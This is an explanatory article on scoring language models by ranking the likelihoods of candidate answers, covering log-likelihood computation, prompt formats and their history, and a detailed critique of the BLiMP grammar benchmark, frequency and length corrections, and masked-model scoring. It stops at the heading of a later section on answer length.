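# Scoring language models by comparing the likelihoods of candidate answers: how it works and where it misleads

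## How a likelihood ranking is computed and what it assumes

A language model takes in text and estimates how probable each possible next piece of text is. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test items with known answers. Many of the best-known benchmarks provide two or more candidate texts, or options, for each item and never require the model to write anything. The tester computes the probability the model gives to each option and counts the item as correct if the right option scores highest. The benchmark score is the percentage of correct items. The procedure has several names, including "ranked classification" in *Byte Language Models* (2026) and "log-likelihood ranking" in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026). "Likelihood ranking" here covers all the variants.

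BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one, StoryCloze offers two endings to a short story, and HellaSwag gives four continuations of an everyday scene. ARC contains grade-school science questions, and MMLU contains questions in 57 subjects. Treating the resulting percentages as measures of grammar, common sense or knowledge, as readers commonly do, relies on assumptions that the computation does not check.

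### From tokens to a log-likelihood

Language models process and predict text in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Out of One, Many* (2022), a study that used GPT-3 to imitate samples of people, gives the usual formal definition of a language model as a conditional probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Here x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are the tokens so far and xₙ is the next one. The model returns a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers add up to 1.

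Most options run to several tokens, while the model supplies probabilities for one token at a time. The chain rule of probability bridges the two: the probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end. Products of this kind shrink fast. A text of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Testers therefore add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities. For a prompt x and an option a that consists of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, the log-likelihood is

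log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁)

The log probability is negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. Because the logarithm rises with the probability, ranking the options by either one gives the same order. The basic ranking rule is to compute log P(a | x) for every option and take the option with the highest value as the model's answer.

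Suppose the prompt is "Question: What melts in the sun? Answer:" and the options are "an ice cube", which is correct, and "a clay brick". The probabilities below are invented. Each is conditional on the prompt and the option's earlier tokens.

| Option | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ice cube | an 0.10, ice 0.20, cube 0.50 | 0.01 | −2.303 − 1.609 − 0.693 = −4.605 |
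| a clay brick | a 0.30, clay 0.002, brick 0.25 | 0.00015 | −1.204 − 6.215 − 1.386 = −8.805 |

Because −4.605 is higher than −8.805, the model's answer is "an ice cube" and the item counts as correct. The clay brick had the higher score after one token, since "a" was more probable than "an", but only the total matters. The model gives the correct option a probability of one in a hundred, and almost 99 per cent of its probability lies on texts that begin with neither option. This does not affect the result, which depends only on which option is more probable, and the ice cube is about 67 times as probable as the brick.

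The software for this calculation is simple, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes it step by step. The program joins the prompt and the option, leaving off the option's last token because nothing after that token needs predicting. It then runs the sequence through the model once, which gives a prediction at every position, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. For the ice cube, the input is the prompt followed by "an ice", and the last three predictions give the probabilities of "an", "ice" and "cube". An item with four options needs at most four runs. A one-token option doesn't need its own run if there is another option, because the other option's run already includes its probability.

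How the prompt and option are joined can affect the score. Tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, may cut the joined text differently from the two parts separately, and many treat a word with a space before it as a different token from the same word without one. Careless formatting can therefore make the tester score a token sequence that was rare in the model's training data. Biderman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the option.

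The plain sum is one of several possible scores. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization*, a note by Leo Gao, explains that models give probabilities only for the next token, which leaves a choice of how to score longer continuations. The most common alternative to the sum is length normalisation, which divides the log-likelihood by the option's number of tokens, characters or bytes.

### One question in three formats

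The ranking rule does not settle what the prompt contains or which text the tester scores. Three formats are in use, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare them side by side. Applied to the question about the sun, they look like this:

| Format | What the model reads | Texts scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | Question: What melts in the sun? Answer: | "an ice cube" and "a clay brick" |
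| Letter | Question: What melts in the sun? A. an ice cube B. a clay brick Answer: | "A" and "B" |
| Hybrid | Question: What melts in the sun? - an ice cube - a clay brick Answer: | "an ice cube" and "a clay brick" |

In the cloze format, the model sees only the question, and the tester scores the full text of each option separately as a continuation. This is close to what a language model normally does, but some questions can only be answered by comparing the options. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, mentions the option "none of the above", which is meaningless to a model that hasn't seen the other options. *In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) gives the example of a question about which of several things has the greatest mass, where "puppy" is correct if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if one of them is a horse.

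The letter format lists the options in the prompt with labels and scores only the labels. A label is normally a single token, so the sum above reduces to one term. However, the model must also match an option's content to its letter and then predict that letter. The hybrid format also lists the options in the prompt but scores their full text, so the model can compare them without having to produce a label. For this format, Qian and colleagues list the options without letters, while Biderman and colleagues keep the letters in the prompt.

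The choice of format for each benchmark is largely a matter of convention. *Write Back the Δ* (2026), a paper on a change to model architecture, follows a common pattern of scoring MMLU by the answer letters, and ARC and HellaSwag by the full text of their options. It reports all three results as accuracies, although ranking letters and ranking full answers are rather different tasks.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and worked examples

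These tests are used on both base models and instruction-tuned models. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests and hold conversations. Without that further training, a model continues a question as text instead of treating it as a request, and a plausible continuation of an exam question may be another exam question.

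One remedy is to show the model what sort of continuation the tester expects. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper presenting GPT-3, made this standard practice. The prompt begins with several solved items, called in-context examples, and ends with the item under test. The examples are only text in the prompt and do not change the model's parameters. The paper distinguishes few-shot tests, typically with 10 to 100 examples, from one-shot tests with a single example and zero-shot tests with none. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited the number of examples. Qian and colleagues explain that base models in particular need such help because a short prompt alone may not make the task clear.

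The number of examples is set by convention for each benchmark. *Write Back the Δ* uses none for the easier part of ARC, 25 for the harder part, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for MMLU. Gu and colleagues use five for every task and choose them by hand, partly to balance the correct letters. If the correct answers were four As and one B, the model might learn to favor A.

Likelihood ranking also works on instruction-tuned models. These models normally receive text in a chat template, a fixed layout of special markers that separates the user's words from the model's, but testers often leave it out. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, score eight instruction-tuned models on plain text that ends in "Answer:", because a cloze score is by definition the log-probability of a continuation of the prompt. *Synthetic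 Persona Pretraining* (2026) also drops the template for ARC, even after fine-tuning, on the grounds that the markers put the model into an assistant mode and make comparisons between models unfair. That choice is defensible, but it tests the model on text in a form its users seldom send.

### Where the practice came from and why it spread

Current practice goes back to the GPT-3 evaluations of 2020. For tasks with several options, the GPT-3 paper gave the model some solved items and the context of the item under test, then compared the likelihood of each completion. One of its ARC items asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together to warm them. The options are dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil and palms covered with lotion, but the prompt did not list them. According to Gu and colleagues, this cloze format entered the field here because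 OpenAI's researchers got much better performance from it than from lettered options. Other developers adopted it. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on Meta's family of language models, follows the GPT-3 paper in its choice of tasks and selects the completion with the highest likelihood given the context. Lettered options were slower to catch on for testing large language models. In 2022, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* could name only two papers on such models that had used them, the ones on DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

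However, OpenAI did not release its evaluation code. ARC and HellaSwag are older than GPT-3, and Biderman and colleagues note that their creators left no reference procedure for testing a model of this type. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, software from the open research group EleutherAI, largely filled the gap. Its original citation entry, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, is dated September 2021. The harness stores each benchmark as a short configuration file that fixes the prompt, the options and the scoring rule, and for many tasks it uses the versions in the GPT-3 paper. EleutherAI's page for the software lists hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations that have used it. The harness also ran the calculations for the Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely read public ranking of models. Many of the choices behind a published score are therefore defaults set in 2020 or 2021.

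The most basic advantage of likelihood ranking is that it simplifies grading. A correct written answer can take many forms, and Biderman and colleagues observe that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Ranking a closed list of options avoids this problem. It also gives exactly one answer per item, barring ties, so graders don't have to extract the answer from the model's text. When models wrote their answers, *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) relied on pattern-matching rules to extract a single choice from each response. Such rules can miss a correct answer in an unexpected layout.

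The case for likelihood scoring is even stronger for base models. Borchmann describes it as a way to confine the model to the candidate answers, which gives meaningful results even for a model that cannot follow instructions, including the unfinished versions that developers save during training. Developers rely on these results to make decisions. To choose between collections of training text, for example, they may train a small model on each and compare the scores. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a suite of benchmarks for such decisions that includes both lettered tasks and tasks that rank full continuations.

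Ranking can also take less computation than having the model write an answer. It takes one run per option, whereas the model must produce a written answer token by token, and the answer may be hundreds of tokens long. The procedure is repeatable because it involves no random choice of words. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) names the exact version of the harness's code whose task definitions it follows, so anyone can rebuild the same prompts. However, Abbas and colleagues found that some models compressed to 8-bit precision changed their answers depending on which other items the computer processed in the same batch.

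The main restriction on likelihood ranking is that the tester needs the model's probabilities, and many companies that offer models over the internet return only text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* therefore ranks options by likelihood for models with public parameters and has closed models write their answers. So likelihood ranking is mainly a tool for open models and for developers who test their own models.

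### Four assumptions behind the score

A benchmark score is meant to measure something that nobody can observe directly, and Abbas and colleagues repeat the standard point that its users must check whether it does. A likelihood ranking shows only that, after a given prompt, the model gives one string of tokens a higher probability than the other candidate strings. Concluding from this that the model knows, for example, that ice melts in the sun requires four assumptions.

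1. The options differ in score only because of the property tested. A log-likelihood reflects everything that makes a text probable, including how many tokens it has, how common its words are and how often they occur together. If "an ice cube" beats "a clay brick" merely because people write about ice cubes more often, the model would have preferred it after a question about building materials as well. The score then rises without any knowledge of melting. With other options the same bias would lower it.

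2. The listed wording stands for the answer it expresses. The tester wants to know how much probability the model gives to the idea of ice, but the calculation covers a single string. "Ice", "a block of ice" and "frozen water" express much the same answer, and whatever probability the model gives them does not count towards "an ice cube". A model may therefore favour the right idea and still lose the item because its probability went to wordings that are not on the list.

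3. Only someone with the ability tested can reject the wrong options. Every ranking is relative to its competitors. Put "a Tuesday" in place of the clay brick, and a model can find the right answer from the fact that weekdays are not the sort of thing that melts. Less obvious flaws could have the same effect, for instance a set of wrong options that all share a style the correct ones lack. In that case the item tests whether the model can spot the flaw, and the label on the benchmark names an ability that the model never had to use.

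4. The top-ranked option is what the model would answer in use. In the worked example the correct option had a probability of 0.01. Asked the same question without a list, the model might well write "chocolate", or something false, since either could be more probable than both options together. Current models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer as well, and a likelihood ranking leaves no room for one. For someone who studies what a base model has absorbed from its training text, this may not matter much. It matters a great deal to anyone who reads the score as a forecast of what the model will tell its users.

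## BLiMP: comparing the probabilities of whole sentences

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests knowledge of English grammar. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one small respect, one acceptable and the other not, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The tester ranks the two whole sentences by log-likelihood, without a question or prompt, and guessing gives 50 per cent. Because the two sentences share almost everything that makes a text probable or improbable, BLiMP comes close to meeting the first of the four assumptions behind a likelihood ranking, that the options differ in score only because of the property tested.

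### How the pairs are made

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) consists of 67,000 pairs. Linguists wrote 67 sentence templates, and a program filled each one 1,000 times. The program's vocabulary has more than 3,000 entries, each labelled with its grammatical and semantic features, so that a verb that needs an object gets a suitable one. The templates fall into 12 groups, which cover most of the phenomena that syntax textbooks treat as core. Five of the groups appear below, with the percentage of pairs that two models and individual human judges got right in the original tests.

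| Group | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | Individual humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Pronoun agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
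| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 12 groups | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

Argument structure concerns which verbs can take which objects. Negative polarity items are words such as "any" and "ever", which need a negation or something similar nearby. Islands are parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move.

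To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each template to 20 native speakers, who picked the better sentence in each pair, the same task the models are given. The majority vote matched the intended answer in 96.4 per cent of cases. Individual judges matched it in 88.6 per cent, and this is the human figure usually reported beside the models' scores. Two further templates failed the check and are not in the benchmark.

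### Scores in 2019 and since

The weakest model in the original tests, a 5-gram model, scored 61.2 per cent. It predicts each word from the previous four, using counts of word sequences in 3.1 billion tokens of news text. Two neural networks trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored just under 70 per cent, and GPT-2, trained on perhaps 8 billion tokens, scored 81.5. The amount of training text seemed to matter most, because four versions of GPT-2 with 117 million to 1.56 billion parameters all scored about 84 per cent in a separate run.

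Scores have risen since then, but less than one might expect. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested seven base models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found an average of 79.7 per cent on the original pairs. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, puts the average of 134 published BLiMP results at 72 per cent, though many of those come from small models. Current models almost never write an ungrammatical sentence by accident, so it is hard to read a score near 80 as the share of English grammar they have learned. Some of the missing 20 points must come from the pairs or from how they are scored.

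Some phenomena remain harder than others. *BLiMPPI* (2026) collects minimal pairs for polarity items in many languages and compares the results with those from MultiBLiMP, an earlier multilingual collection. In Dutch, six models averaged 87.9 per cent on the polarity items and 96.3 per cent on MultiBLiMP. The models differed widely on the polarity items, with Gemma 27B scoring 95.8 per cent and OLMo 32B only 68.7 per cent.

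A high BLiMP score is also weak evidence that a model understands meaning. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether models understand what a grammatical construction conveys, for example that "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies Emma is harder to help. Models reached high BLiMP accuracy early in training, but their scores on these items rose slowly, and even models with 70 billion parameters failed on some constructions.

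### What the pairing cancels out

A sentence can be improbable because it is badly formed or because people seldom have reason to say it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turn this observation into a small mathematical model that shows why pairs help. A speaker first picks a message m, with probability P(m), and then puts it into words. Usually the result follows the grammar, but with a small probability ε it contains an error. For a grammatical sentence s and an ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one error away from it, the model gives approximately

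log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + log A

where A is roughly constant and reflects how many different errors the speaker could have made and how probable the messages of neighbouring sentences are. Subtracting the second line from the first removes P(m). What remains, −log ε − log A, depends on the error and not on the message. If ε times A is one in a thousand, the grammatical sentence is a thousand times as probable as its partner, whether the two are about cats or about glaciers.

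The cancellation fails when the two sentences suggest different messages. Hu and colleagues give the example of "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical, but people write about a "he" far more often than about a Cordelia, and this can outweigh the error. A model that gives the second sentence the higher probability may still have learned the rule. The same thing happens on a small scale with GPT-2, which assigns a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because texts rarely mention several moons.

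Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. As it predicts, the log-likelihoods of the two sentences in a pair are positively correlated, and the correlation is weaker when the sentences differ more in meaning. The difference between the two log-likelihoods also correlates with the difference between human ratings of the same sentences. In English, this second correlation was weaker for less closely matched pairs, as predicted, but the Chinese data showed no clear pattern.

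### What the pairing leaves open

The two sentences in a BLiMP pair have the same number of vocabulary entries, but not always the same number of words or tokens. "Visit" and "drop by" are one entry each, so one sentence may have an extra word. Each extra token lowers the summed log probability, which favors the sentence with fewer tokens. Warstadt and colleagues note that differences in word count generally fall at random on the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. These differences therefore add noise to the average and can decide single items, but they do not bias the overall score.

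The frequency of the changed word is harder to dismiss. In the pair about the truck, "clearly" competes with "ever", and whichever word is more common in that kind of sentence has an advantage unrelated to negation. When a template always compares the same few words, the advantage recurs from pair to pair. Some of the *BLiMPPI* results look like an extreme case of this. EuroLLM 9B chose the acceptable sentence in only 3 of 47 Icelandic pairs (6.4 per cent), while guessing would give about half. A score this low means that something in the sentences, possibly the frequency of the competing words, raised the probability of the wrong one nearly every time.

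A third gap concerns the text after the critical word. Warstadt and colleagues use the pair "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". The error lies in the verb, but the sum includes "numerous" as well, and "are numerous" is a much more common phrase than "is numerous". With invented probabilities, it could go like this:

| Sentence | Verb after "The cats" | "numerous" after the verb | Product |
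|---|---|---|---|
| The cats are numerous | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| The cats is numerous | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.000006 |

After "The cats", this model gives "is" the higher probability, which is the mistake the item should catch. The probabilities of the last word then reverse the result, so the item counts as correct. A model can also give the correct verb the higher probability and still fail the item because of the words that follow.

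Prefix scoring avoids this by comparing only one word from each sentence. In the one-prefix method, the sentences begin identically, and the tester compares the probabilities of the first words that differ, such as "eats" and "eat" after "The cat". In the two-prefix method, the openings differ but the critical word is the same, so the tester compares the probability of "eats" after "The cat" with its probability after "The cats". Using the same word removes the effect of its frequency, although the openings may still differ in how strongly they suggest it.

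Warstadt and colleagues compared all three methods on templates that allow it. The averages were similar, but results for individual phenomena differed. Transformer-XL, one of the two models trained on Wikipedia, did much worse on agreement and reflexive pronouns with full sentences than with prefixes, so irrelevant words at the end often reversed its choice. GPT-2 did better on reflexive pronouns with full sentences. Warstadt and colleagues chose full sentences because many templates do not fit the prefix methods, which require the error to appear at one specific word and no earlier. That is reasonable for an overall score, but a claim that a model has or lacks a particular rule also needs the prefix result.

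### Replacing the common words with rare ones

BLiMP's vocabulary consists mostly of common words, so its scores don't show whether models apply a rule or merely recognise familiar combinations. White and Arase rebuilt all 67 templates with words from three frequency bands, changing only the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and again generated 1,000 pairs per template in each band. They measured frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point is a tenfold increase. To see how familiar the combinations were, they looked up pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, in COCA, a large corpus of American English.

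| Version | Zipf range | Occurrences per million words | Word pairs not found in COCA | Mean accuracy, seven base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | not fixed, median 4.3 | not fixed | 9.3% | 79.7% |
| High frequency | 3.5 to 5.5 | 3 to 316 | 17.7% | 77.5% |
| Low frequency | 2.4 to 3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 | 71.3% | 76.9% |
| Very low frequency | 1.2 to 2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 | 86.3% | 76.0% |

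Rare words made the sentences much less probable. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log-likelihood per word of the grammatical sentences fell by 2.58, which in natural logarithms makes each word about 13 times less probable and an eight-word sentence several hundred million times less probable. The ranking within pairs hardly changed. From the high to the very low frequency band, the drop in accuracy ranged from 0.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B to 2.6 points for Gemma-4-31B. Rare words lowered the probability of both sentences in a pair, as expected from the cancellation in Hu and colleagues' model.

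The average loss is small, but losses are large on a few templates, all of which require knowledge of a particular word. One passive template fell by 14.1 points and another by 9.6. In a typical pair, enterprisers "were lugged by the gasman" or "were lolled by the gasman", and only someone who knows that "loll" takes no object can tell which is right. Templates in which the choice of reflexive pronoun depends on gender lost between 7 and 10 points. Recognizing that "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is correct requires knowing that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun.

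Accuracy on agreement, which is marked by word endings, held steady or improved. The largest gain, 9.1 points, came on sentences in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong form "have" would sound natural right after "sergeants". The rare-word version replaces "sergeants" with "zombis", and because "zombis have" is very rare in writing, the noun does less to raise the probability of "have".

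White and Arase checked several other explanations for the losses. Sentences with rare words have more tokens, about 14 instead of 10, but the decline remained when White and Arase compared only pairs with similar numbers of tokens. People also did worse as the words became rarer. Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs, and on the templates where models declined, the speakers' accuracy on the pairs they decided fell from 97.7 to 87.7 per cent. They left a third of the pairs with the rarest words undecided, mostly because they did not know the words. For a few templates, White and Arase ran out of suitable rare verbs and used more common ones, which makes those results less reliable.

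The study also found that instruction tuning can lower the score. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-4-31B averaged 58.9 per cent over the three bands, against 77.4 for the base model, though it did far better when asked in words whether a sentence was acceptable. Instruction tuning lowered the Qwen model's score only slightly and raised the Llama model's by a point. An instruction-tuned model's low BLiMP score may therefore not be due to poor knowledge of grammar.

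"Rare" in these tests means rare for a human reader. Meta trained Llama-3-70B on about 15 trillion tokens. If that text resembled ordinary English, even the rarest words in the lowest band would each occur in it more than a hundred thousand times. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) studied words that are rare in a model's own training text. For 16 small models trained on 10 or 100 million words, they counted how often each word occurred in the training text and used a larger model to write sentences with words that occurred anywhere from once to more than 512 times.

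Their items are sets of four sentences. Swapping the nouns in "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" makes two wrong sentences, so each noun appears in one correct sentence and one wrong one. A model that gives "cat" a higher probability than "boat" everywhere gets one comparison right and the other wrong, so a model that relies only on word frequency cannot score above 50 per cent. Ordinary minimal pairs lack this control for word frequency.

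For the models trained on 10 million words, accuracy fell by 31.9 points between the most common and the rarest words when the swap tested meaning, and by 12.6 points when it tested agreement. With 100 million words, it fell by 29.1 and 7.9 points. Algayres and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls less on agreement because a tokeniser may split off the plural "-s", so a model can detect a mismatch without having learned the noun. As White and Arase also found, general rules carry over to rare words better than facts about the words themselves. The results also show that the drop in accuracy, though small on average on FreqBLiMP, is larger for words that appear only a few times in a model's training data.

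### Correcting a sentence's score for frequency and length

Linguists often want to score sentences that have no partner, for instance to compare a model with people's ratings of single sentences. Pairing cannot help there, so researchers adjust the log-likelihood instead. The most widely used adjustment is SLOR, the syntactic log-odds ratio:

SLOR = (p − u) / ℓ

Here p is the sentence's log-likelihood, ℓ is its number of tokens, and u is the log-likelihood it would have if each token were drawn independently according to its overall frequency, which is the sum of the logarithms of those frequencies. Suppose a sentence of five common tokens has p = −20 and u = −35, and a sentence of five rare ones has p = −30 and u = −45. The first is about 22,000 times as probable, but both have a SLOR of 3. The score measures how much, on average, the preceding text raises a token's log-probability above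 its usual level.

When the two sentences of a minimal pair have the same number of tokens, SLOR changes the comparison only by adjusting for the frequencies of the words that differ. The shared words contribute the same amount to u in both sentences, so they cancel. SLOR would therefore correct for the difference in frequency between "clearly" and "ever" but leave most other pairs almost unchanged.

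The formula assumes that frequency and length affect every model equally. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* with human ratings of 1,450 sentences and models from two families, Pythia and OPT. They replaced SLOR with a more flexible formula,

(p − βu + γ) / ℓ

and let the ratings determine β and γ for each model. SLOR is the special case in which β is 1 and γ is 0. For every model the best β was below 1 and the best γ above 0, so SLOR corrects too much for both frequency and length. The best β also shrank as the models grew. Larger models predict rare words better when the context calls for them, and their scores therefore need less correction.

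With the fitted values, the correlation with human ratings rose by as much as 0.17 over SLOR. The two largest gains were for two of the largest Pythia models, so a fixed correction understates how well large models in particular match human ratings. Fitting the values requires collecting human ratings first, and the fitted values may not hold for other kinds of sentence.

### Models that fill in blanks

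All of this assumes a model that reads from left to right. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides, and the chain rule does not apply to their predictions. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) studies in detail. The tester hides one token at a time, asks for the log-probability of the hidden token given all the others, and adds up the results:

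PLL(W) = log P(w₁ | all other tokens) + … + log P(wₙ | all other tokens)

This takes one run of the model per token. The total is not a log probability of the sentence, because the model uses each token to predict the others and also predicts it from them.

Rare words that the tokeniser splits get very high scores just because they are in pieces. BERT reads "souvenir" as three tokens, "so", "uven" and "ir". When the tester hides only one of them, the other two make it easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this inflation can even reverse the normal effect of length, so that sentences with more tokens score higher. Their correction hides the current piece together with all later pieces of the same word. The model then has to predict "so" from the rest of the sentence alone, "uven" with the help of "so", and "ir" with the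 help of both.

The choice also affects scores on BLiMP, even though the paired sentences are closely matched. The correction raised the score from 85.4 to 86.7 per cent for the smaller RoBERTa model and from 86.5 to 87.5 for the larger one, while hiding the whole word at once gave 85.4 and 85.9. These shifts are about as large as the effect of rare words in White and Arase's tests. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses another variant, which hides either one token or six and keeps whichever gives the better result on each task. Picking the better score after seeing both raises the average somewhat, even if neither method is an improvement.

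*The Grammar of Transformers* finds that masked models tend to beat left-to-right models of the same size on BLiMP, and suggests that training on both sides of a word produces better representations of sentences. That explanation may be right, but the two kinds of model are scored differently, and a gap of a few points could come from the scoring.

### Can simple rules pass the test?

Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, doubt that a model needs any grammar to do well on BLiMP. They dispute the third assumption, that only someone with the ability tested can reject the wrong options. Each template produces 1,000 sentences with much the same structure, so a crude rule that works for one will usually work for the rest. In four of the six templates for subject-verb agreement, the verb is right next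 to its noun. In the other two, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A rule that matches the verb to the first noun therefore gets all six right without any notion of a subject.

They wrote a simple rule of this kind for each template, using only the order and form of the words. The rules solved 14 templates perfectly and averaged 84.35 per cent, which is higher than GPT-2's score in 2019 and the average of the seven recent models. The comparison is not quite fair, because people who had seen the answers wrote the rules one template at a time, whereas a language model gets no hint of what an item tests. The result still shows that a high score is possible without using sentence structure.

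They also trained two 5-gram models on a few million words of speech to children, one on the words and one on their parts of speech. On more than 20 of the 67 templates, at least one of them beat BabyBERTa, a neural model trained on the same text.

Warstadt and colleagues anticipated part of this. They take the 5-gram model's score of 61.2 per cent as a sign that local word sequences are not enough for the benchmark as a whole, and they warn against treating success on one phenomenon as proof of human-like knowledge. In their example, which concerns questions with a moved object, the models recognised the error when a sentence lacked a necessary gap, but not when it had a gap it should not have had, so they had not learned the general rule. On this view, the evidence is the pattern of results across several related templates, which is lost in the single percentage that most papers report.

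The rare-word results are partial evidence that models don't pass BLiMP by recalling familiar word combinations. Scores fell by less than four points when 86 per cent of the combinations were ones that COCA does not contain, whereas they should have collapsed if models relied on recall. However, the rare-word sentences use the same templates, so a model that matches every verb to the first noun would do as well with "zombis" as with "sergeants".

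Templates can produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that both sentences of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues answer that oddness might interact with the grammatical error, and that it affects human judgments even when people choose between two sentences. They recommend examples from linguistics papers and a textbook instead, with eight hand-written sentences for each of 519 sentence types and human ratings for all of them. On these sentences, the models' scores varied much more within a type than the human ratings did.

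The recommended sentences also have a weakness, which is that the two sentences in a pair can differ in meaning. Among examples from the same journal, *Linguistic Inquiry*, Hu and colleagues found a pair that compares "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". These sentences convey different messages, so P(m) no longer cancels and the comparison can make a model look worse than it is. Templates give tighter control but less variety than collected examples, so a convincing claim about a model's grammar would need both.

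### Whether probability can stand for grammaticality

The most fundamental objection is that probability is the wrong thing to measure. Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence that nobody had any reason to say but that English speakers recognise as well formed. Evelina Leivada and colleagues have applied the argument to language models. If probability reflected grammar, grammatical sentences should score above some threshold and ungrammatical ones below it. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that has to compare it with another sentence already differs from a human speaker.

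No score threshold cleanly separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues tested this by pooling the sentences from five English collections and ignoring the pairing. They measured success with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. The AUC never exceeded 0.75 for GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B, whether the score was the plain log-likelihood, SLOR or one of three other adjusted scores. On standard pairs, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80 per cent of the time.

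Both sides accept this result but disagree about what it means. Leivada and colleagues take it to show that the models lack a clear distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues reply that any good model of real text must behave this way, because messages differ enormously in probability, and a grammatical sentence about something unusual will often score below an ungrammatical one about something ordinary. Length alone makes a threshold impossible, because grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, and as they grow their probability eventually drops below that of any given short ungrammatical sentence. The argument against a threshold seems sound. It shows that a failure to separate unpaired sentences is no evidence against the models having a separate representation of grammar, but it does not show that they have one.

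Other researchers keep single-sentence scores but try to correct them. *Frequency, Acceptability, and Selection* (2020) describes the view of Alexander Clark, Shalom Lappin and colleagues that acceptability comes in degrees, and that log-probability adjusted for length and word frequency captures much of it. The human ratings in Tjuatja and colleagues' study partly support this view. A fitted correction brings the scores closer to the ratings, but they still match less closely than the ratings of two groups of people match each other.

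More direct evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal activity. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for grammaticality predict it better than sentence probability does, and that the two scores correlate only moderately. Grammatical sentences are on average more probable, so a probe might be detecting probability instead. To test for this, *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trains probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. If probes still predict grammaticality in such tests, a model's knowledge of grammar is at least partly distinct from the probabilities it assigns, and the model may get a BLiMP item wrong despite having the relevant knowledge.

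## Answer length and attempts to correct for it

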